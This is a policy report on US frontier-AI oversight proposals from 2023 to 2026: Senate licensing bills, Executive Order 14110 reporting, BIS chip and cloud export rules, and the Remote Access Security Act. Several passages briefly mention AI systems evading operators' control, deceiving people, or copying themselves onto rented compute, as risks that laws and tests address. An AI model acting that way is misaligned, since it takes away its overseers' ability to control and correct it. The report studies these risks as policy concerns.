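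The framework covers a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the model is either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The second condition would exempt a large weather model.

Duties would begin with companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI. They would report big purchases or heavy use to an oversight agency and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Next, a developer would notify the agency before starting to train a frontier model. The developer would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and secure the model against theft.

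The developer would need a licence only to release the model. The agency would evaluate the safeguards against only the four risks, then choose a tier. It could license a low-risk model for anyone to download, and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use.

The senators left the choice of agency open and offered four options:

- **A coordinating body.** Several agencies would share the work, as they do on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.
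- **The Commerce Department.** It already had NIST for standards and BIS for export controls.
- **The Energy Department.** It had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
- **A new agency.** The senators thought frontier models might not fit any existing agency's jurisdiction.

All three stages have counterparts in the research. The hardware reports resemble the visibility measures in Sastry and colleagues' paper, the notice before training resembles Bengio's registration requirement, and the tiers resemble the graded outcomes in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But the letter's 28 footnotes cite none of these works, and the letter does not document where the licensing scheme came from. The senators credited President Biden's 2023 executive order for the compute threshold. On the risks, they cited government threat assessments, congressional testimony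 and studies of whether language models help people make biological weapons, including work by RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe even in well-meaning hands. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for addressing extreme risks at all but argued that the framework should also cover loss of control. This was a real gap, because under the April framework a model that was useless to terrorists but tended to evade its operators' control would have qualified for the most permissive licence.

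### What changed in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024. They based it on the April framework, according to Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), keeps the framework's compute threshold and adds radiological weapons to the list of risks, but much of the rest is different.

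| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Four options | A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice; developer follows federal standards for safety testing and security |
| Before release | Developer needs a licence, in tiers | Developer tests the model and notifies the office, which may review it and forbid release |
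| Chip sellers and cloud companies | Report large purchases or heavy use; vet customers, especially foreign ones | Check foreign customers only |
| Data centres | No separate duty | Owners report the location of very large ones |
| Penalties | Not specified | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a forbidden model |

The December bill replaced the licence with a veto. Under the April plan, a developer could not release a model until the agency approved it. Under the December bill, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the office, submit the results and give notice. The head of the office, a new under secretary of commerce, could then choose to begin a review, which had to finish within 90 days. If the review found that the developer had done too little about the listed risks, the under secretary could forbid the release, but would have to explain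 why. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish before releasing a model. It forbids releasing a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, and it lets the Commerce Department set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, a company might release a model the day after giving notice. A ban three months later would do little good for a model that anyone can download.

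Under the bill, the office would first establish a "baseline risk", meaning how capable a person is of creating one of the listed threats without access to any covered model. The evaluation would then measure how much the model adds to that risk. This avoids penalising a model for repeating what a library book contains. Because the baseline excludes all covered models, a developer also couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor already sells one just as dangerous.

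The rule on data centres would miss some facilities that could train a covered model. Owners would have to report a facility that could perform 10^20 operations a second, equal to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed, it would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in under 12 days. A facility with a tenth as many chips would take about 116 days, well within a normal training schedule, but its owner would not have to report it. Because the bill also dropped the notice before training, the office might first hear of a covered model when the developer was ready to release it. The developer would still have to report on its testing and security standards, but the bill sets no deadline for those reports relative to the start of training.

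The customer checks are based directly on export-control law. They would apply to sellers of chips and computers in four export-control categories, including 3A090 and 4A090 from the October 2022 rule, and to companies that rent out computing power. Both groups would record a foreign customer's name, internet address and true owners, and where the customer would use the product. An American company buying the same chips would face no check. The April framework had mostly emphasized foreign customers but covered domestic ones too.

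The title changed even more than the duties. In April the senators had called their plan a "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks". The December bill was named the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, though its main effect would be to create an office that could stop American companies from releasing their products. The April letter had already insisted that American industry must keep its advantage over foreign adversaries, and the bill repeats that passage almost word for word. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, an announcement from the Office of Senator Angus King, also presents federal oversight as a way to safeguard national security. The bill came six weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and its title looks like an attempt to sell a safety bill to colleagues who cared more about China.

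The Senate referred Romney's bill to the Commerce Committee fifteen days before the Congress ended, which left no time to pass it, and Romney was retiring. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a record of science legislation, lists the bill's introduction as the only action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks it as defunct. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* had called it the first federal bill for robust oversight of frontier AI. Hawley and Blumenthal's act the following year used the same threshold and a very similar definition of deployment but dropped the veto and the customer checks.

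### Objections to licensing, and what the sponsors answered

Small developers might not be able to afford the paperwork. Romney and his colleagues replied that their rules would apply to "only the very largest and most advanced models", and they wrote in both the letter and the bill that new requirements should not bar new entrants. This is a good answer for companies that train models from scratch, because few small companies can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a run takes about 28 million hours on an H100 at full speed, and would cost about $140 million if an hour cost $2 and the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

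A start-up that adapts a very large downloadable model could have the same duties as the company that built it. The December 2024 bill treats anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as its developer, and fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, can be cheap. The 2025 act covers anyone who owns a covered system or "substantially modifies" one. Under that act, ten days of violations would cost the start-up at least $10 million. The sponsors could have fixed this with an exemption based on revenue or on the compute used for the modification, but neither bill has one.

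A related worry is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules or the regulator. Officials may go easy on an industry they came from or hope to join, or large companies may support costly rules because their smaller competitors can't meet them. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit capture and the "revolving door" between government and industry. Such rules don't prevent companies from supporting regulation to keep competitors out. The Romney group's statement on new entrants does address that problem, but it appears in a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding expression of opinion.

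The witness list gave people reason to suspect that licensing would protect established companies. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency while running the best-known AI company in the world, and Microsoft's president testified at the hearing on the framework. Bengio and Marcus asked for similar things without having such a product to protect, so the companies' support doesn't show that licensing was a bad idea. But it is a reason to scrutinize the details, especially who pays the fixed costs of compliance.

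If Washington holds up American models for months, Chinese companies may catch up. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, gives the Romney group's reply to this concern, accepting that new laws should "protect America's competitive edge" and avoid discouraging innovation. The bill therefore limited reviews to 90 days and to a short list of weapons risks. It would also have covered any foreign model above the threshold that people in the United States can use, so a Chinese company would have needed to submit to the same tests to serve American customers, but not to operate inside China.

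The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed export controls to slow China down, instead of sparing American companies from regulation. The 2025 act doesn't include those controls. By then, as FedScoop reported, President Trump had moved away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach to AI, and his administration had shown little interest in the mandatory tests the two senators were proposing.

### Federal proposals in 2026

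On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) in the House with four co-sponsors from both parties. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, the bill took its section on frontier oversight from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. It is the closest House counterpart to the two Senate bills, although its title mentions evaluation and reporting but not licences.

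In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a stronger measure, which might impose a "duty of care" on AI developers. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is more flexible than a compute threshold or a fixed list of tests, because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. It is also vaguer, so a developer might not know whether it had complied until the Secretary asked for proof.

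On September 10, Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic partner in the talks, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee wouldn't act before the November election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

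Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described a measure from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Hawley's bipartisan bill was still pending. None of the three sponsors could give a date for a vote, and senators from both parties expected no progress. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained the delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

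By August 2026, three states had enacted laws on frontier safety while Congress waited, according to ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. ARI also wrote that month that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that description is accurate, the administration was already exercising something like the licensing power it opposed on principle, without the published tests, deadlines and appeals that the Romney bill would have required.

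The November election may change what Congress does, because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Cruz will then lose his chairmanship of the Commerce Committee and his say over when it takes up a bill. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that Democratic leaders have supported legislation on AI risks, though the White House may resist it. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the same shift in early December.

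### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, who had asked senators in 2023 for mandatory tests and a secure chip supply, became the most prominent advocate of a federal law in 2026. In June, his company, Anthropic, proposed a law that would require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay their deployment. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would therefore exempt a start-up that fine-tuned a very large model, which neither Senate bill did. Anthropic (2026) also wanted developers to use outside evaluators and to disclose test results and incidents.

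On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded within companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing the frontier of AI. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei opposed a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He had earlier proposed a slower pace at home alongside continued export controls and cooperation with China on safety.

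The speed limit would be new. It would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column on the plan, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases.

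The Senate bills would not have imposed such a wait, because both define deployment as giving access to people outside the company. A developer could have used a new model internally to help build the next one without asking anyone. This gap was easy to overlook in 2024, when a model's main effects came from its customers, but it is harder to defend now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A power to block training would also go beyond the Romney framework, under which developers would only have had to give notice before a training run. As with any training licence, officials could not test the new model before deciding, but they would have the previous model's test results.

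White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the same Axios column. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies wanted rules that would protect their market position and block new competitors. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to oppose regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

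The charge fits some parts of the outline better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost money whatever a company's size, so they would be a bigger burden for a developer just above the $500 million line than for Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that helps write the tests may also write ones that its own models pass. But the 60- to 90-day wait would hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it. If Amodei keeps the June proposal's size limits, the smallest competitors wouldn't face the rules, and mid-sized companies trying to join the leaders would have the most reason to complain.

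## Reporting rules for training runs, and their repeal in 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies in the United States to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. A dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons or evading human control.

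A developer had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from intruders. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, which attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, the results had to include any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or the possibility that a model could copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

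The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. A developer could report a planned run and start it the same day, and could release a model that had done badly in its tests. The order therefore gave the government the visibility that Sastry and colleagues recommended, but not the means of enforcement they recommended.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. These figures were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. This partly answered the objection that compute thresholds go out of date.

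A separate part of the order covered foreign customers of American cloud companies and led to a January 2024 proposal for customer checks.

### The survey and the proposed quarterly reports

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Regular reports would have followed under a rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register that September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

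| | Executive order, in force until January 2025 | BIS proposal, never in force |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second, in one data centre or several |
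| Timing | "On an ongoing basis"; BIS sent a survey | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would reply with questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

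The draft counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company couldn't halve its total by treating the pair as one. It defined training to include both the first stage and later fine-tuning, but did not specify whether a company should add the stages together. This could matter for a model that fell just short of 10^26 operations in its first stage.

BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The reporting burden was low partly because the 10^26 threshold was, as BIS acknowledged, above "all or virtually all models in use".

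The public comment period closed on October 11, 2024. In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months and warned that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply. BIS had not issued the final rule when Trump revoked the order, so no quarterly reports came due.

### Why the reports went to an export-control agency

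Biden had no AI statute, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure American industry can supply the armed forces. It lets the president require reports and inspect records to study industry's capabilities. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to BIS. The bureau already used it to survey industries important to defence, and planned to collect the AI reports through the same system. The reporting duty was separate from export licensing and applied even if nothing left the country.

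But BIS had to justify the reports in terms of national defence. Its September proposal began with the use of AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity. BIS argued that the government needed to know that models were reliable, because an unreliable one could cause accidents in military equipment, and that they were secure, because an enemy might disable or manipulate them. It even presented the tests for self-replication as a way to prepare the defence industry for misuse by adversaries.

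The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that the order used a Cold War defence law but was driven by broader worries, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. The defence justification was weak in places, though a model that helps people build weapons is plainly a defence matter. The Act also kept the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the survey had been useful.

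By the end of 2024, BIS was collecting the only compulsory federal reports on domestic training and controlling chip sales to China, and it cited national security for both. This probably made it easier to drop the reports and keep the chip controls without appearing to abandon AI security. BIS had already described compute as a national security matter in its October 2022 chip controls, a year before Biden signed the order.

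### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that reached much further than the 2022 rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for some buyers.

Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, says the rule had three tiers. Buyers in the closest allied countries would have faced few limits, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have been almost entirely cut off. Most of the world fell in between and would have faced quotas. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) also describes caps on sales of advanced chips to jurisdictions around the world. According to Jenner & Block's *What's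 Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, and to keep adversaries from getting what they needed to build advanced systems.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies and countries abroad that took certain safety and security measures would receive the most advanced American models and the large clusters needed to train them. BIS could also approve a data-centre operator in advance as a "validated end user", so that it did not need a licence for every shipment. This resembles the "allocation" that Sastry and colleagues had described.

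The rule also restricted exports of model weights, which no American export control had done before, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The weight restriction applied only to the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. An export licence can't control weights that anyone can download. Controlling weights makes sense alongside controlling chips, because a foreign company that obtains a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it.

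Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for the rest.

### The repeals of January and May 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through an order called "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which cancelled a long list of policies. The legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile place Biden's order at item (ggg), which would make it the fifty-ninth. Three days later Trump signed an order on AI itself, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Both titles presented Biden's policy as an obstacle to industry.

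The diffusion rule lasted four months longer. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

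None of these was an argument for selling more chips to China. The same announcement included guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and the tactics smugglers use to divert shipments. Kharon concluded that the administration was focusing more narrowly on China's access. The announcement came within days of the introduction of the Chip Security Act, which had a similar target.

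The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, took up one of the researchers' hardware ideas. It recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using new or existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to ensure that the chips were not in countries of concern. The recommendation put no duty on chipmakers and left out the enforcement features that Fist and his co-authors had wanted.

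### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS had promised a regulation to complete the repeal but was slow to produce it. The agency sent a rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded on May 12, 2026, that the diffusion rule was still the law in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked it to examine the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. An agency must send every new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress can cancel it by joint resolution, and BIS had not done so. BIS argued that it had only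 told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The GAO disagreed because the policy applied to every regulated company and suspended their duties to obtain licences and file reports.

The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control law, so a company that relied on the announcement in 2025 had to consider whether a later administration might prosecute it.

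Companies were also unsure which older controls had survived. Before the diffusion rule, BIS already required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company based in China or with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in another country. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the suspension of the diffusion rule had never covered these buyers, because the requirement was older than the rule. The guidance did let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had illicitly sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries. That is plausible, but the guidance doesn't prove that any such sales took place.

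### The rule for chip foundries

The same uncertainty affected the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued on January 16, 2025, a day after the diffusion rule. The foundry rule, officially *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package the chips.

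It was a response to the discovery by TechInsights researchers in October 2024 that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had made a key part of Huawei's AI processors, although the United States had banned such sales since 2020. A Chinese design firm, Sophgo, had ordered about $500 million of silicon wafers, supposedly for its own products, and diverted them to Huawei, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Until then, a customer could lie to a foundry about what a chip could do and who would use it.

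Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip made with a 14- or 16-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. A customer's own assurance is no longer enough to overcome this presumption, but the foundry can overcome it if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer or the company that packages it.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, wrote to BIS on August 6, 2026, asking it to make clear that this rule was still in effect. The worldwide licence requirement behind it had first appeared in the diffusion rule, so a foundry might argue that BIS had suspended both. Moolenaar knew of no foundry that had stopped complying, and the agency was still treating the rule as in effect; BIS (2026) had postponed one of its deadlines that April. But he worried that a chipmaker could use the ambiguity "as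 cover against any future enforcement actions". He suggested that BIS either issue new guidance or formally repeal the diffusion rule in a way that gives the foundry requirement its own legal basis.

On November 19, 2026, BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It kept the foundry rule and made it stricter, leaving fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is in certain countries. It removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the older list of restricted destinations and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considered diversion likely. Buyers in those five countries whose headquarters or parent companies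 are American are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule's main new control covers remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

### What the government could do without a new law

The executive order got results quickly. BIS sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, whereas Congress has spent more than three years on licensing and testing bills without passing any. The order also required developers to give notice before a run, when officials still had time to ask questions. But officials who learned of a dangerous run could only ask the developer to stop. A president could also revoke the order without Congress, and this happened in 2025, before BIS could set up regular reporting.

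Formal rulemaking gave the diffusion rule little more protection. The 2018 Act mostly leaves BIS to decide which sales to restrict, so a new administration could suspend the rule by press release. BIS wrote in November 2026 that it had never enforced the rule. A statute that ordered BIS to impose a particular control would be harder to set aside, though Congress or a court might still have to make the agency act.

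Congress did not write the reporting duty into law. Romney's bill of December 2024 came closest among the Senate bills. It used the order's thresholds for models and data centres but did not require developers to give notice before training. The order had required that notice regardless of the size of the developer's data centre.

Trump issued an executive order on June 2, 2026, that created a category of "covered frontier models" for the government to examine, but developers' cooperation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing or requiring preclearance". Biden's survey was compulsory, and a later president could issue another under the Defense Production Act as long as Congress keeps that law in force.

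## Cloud computing: from customer checks for safety to limits on Chinese users

Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, so a customer in San Francisco or Shanghai can train a large model without buying or importing any hardware. The October 2022 export controls covered chip sales but not rentals. In 2023 two researchers wanted cloud companies to help the government monitor the largest training runs, regardless of who the customer was. The proposals that followed in Washington applied only to foreign customers, and increasingly to Chinese ones.

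### Egan and Heim's plan for know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check requires a seller or cloud company to identify its customers and report certain ones. American banks already do this to combat money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending the practice to cloud companies, as Microsoft had also suggested.

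The checks would begin at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time, and the government would revise that threshold regularly. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total compute without looking at its code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

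The estimate would be rough because developers run experiments before the final training run. Egan and Heim thought a project's total compute could be two to four times that of the final run, so with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a final run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP could trigger a check.

Customers above the threshold would have to prove they were registered companies, name their directors and ultimate owners, and describe broadly what they wanted the compute for. The cloud company would verify the answers, keep records and watch for unexpected changes in use. It would report customers to the government only if they fitted a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs included being on the Entity List, having strong ties to a country of concern and having unclear funding.

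Another warning sign was a request for far more compute than leading models typically needed. It applied to customers of any nationality and was probably the most useful part of the plan for AI safety, because officials could learn of an unknown American company's plans for an enormous run before it finished. If Congress later made safety standards compulsory, the checks could also help cloud companies refuse compute to developers that hadn't met them. Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tried to rent computers to copy itself, which would be harder if every customer had to be verified as a real legal entity.

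No cloud company would check a developer that trained on its own chips. Egan and Heim left open whether to include such developers, a large omission for a safety scheme, since Google and Microsoft both own data centres and develop AI. Customers might also split a project among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, much as bank customers split deposits to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000. Cloud companies could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

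### The January 2024 proposal

Egan and Heim suggested that the Commerce Department build on a January 2021 order from President Trump. To combat hacking, that order directed the department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign AI training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the department's proposal implemented parts of both orders. Because those parts concerned foreign users, the proposal left out American customers.

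The proposal, published on January 29, 2024, applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (basic computing power on which customers run their own software). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that these providers and their foreign resellers would generally have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Secretary of Commerce would have been able to grant exemptions or restrict customers from particular countries.

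Providers would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A provider that ignored obvious signs of such training would have counted as knowing about it. The department had not yet defined "large." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose.

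The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and removed the basis for the AI reports. Trump's 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks, but the department does not appear to have imposed them. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

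### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. If a company in Shanghai rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, none of these takes place, because the chips stay where they are and keep the same owner. BIS has treated cloud services as outside its controls in several advisory opinions since 2009. Data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East have built businesses on this gap, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). However, sending controlled technology over a cloud connection can still count as an export.

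IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase its supply of advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access, but would not itself forbid anyone to rent a chip. BIS would have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and uses needed a licence.

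The House passed the first version by voice vote on September 9, 2024, but it died in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored a new version in the next Congress. It passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 51–0 and the full House 369–22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July 2026, when Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the NDAA.

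The texts differ in ways that matter for AI safety. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) gave examples of dangerous uses, including training a model that could evade human control through deception, automate cyberattacks or help non-experts make weapons. The wording closely follows the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order. The export-control bill therefore addressed loss of control, one of safety researchers' main concerns, but only for foreign customers.

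The 2026 House text drops the examples. It covers access by any "foreign person" to any item under American export jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, described the bill in debate as limited to people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate bill contains that limit, but the text the House passed does not.

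The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) restores the AI examples but is otherwise narrower. It covers the governments of those four countries, people under their jurisdiction, and companies based there or owned by a parent based there. The Secretary must find that a use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which could be hard to show for an unprecedented training run. The authority would end after ten years.

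The Senate version also covers only infrastructure services. A Chinese company could need a licence to rent bare machines for training a model, but would not need one to train the same model on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs more of the software. IAPS recommends covering managed platforms too.

By contrast, the House version seems broad enough to cover finished software used over the internet, including AI models. BIS might then control who can use an American model as well as who can rent the chips to train one. IAPS notes that the Commerce Secretary had already written to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, and Anthropic shut off access. It is unclear whether existing law covers remote use of a model, but the House bill could settle the question in the government's favour.

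### Chinese subsidiaries and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad to buy chips and use them from China. BIS has required a licence for sales to such subsidiaries since November 2023, but until the agency issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* in May 2026, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in the meantime.

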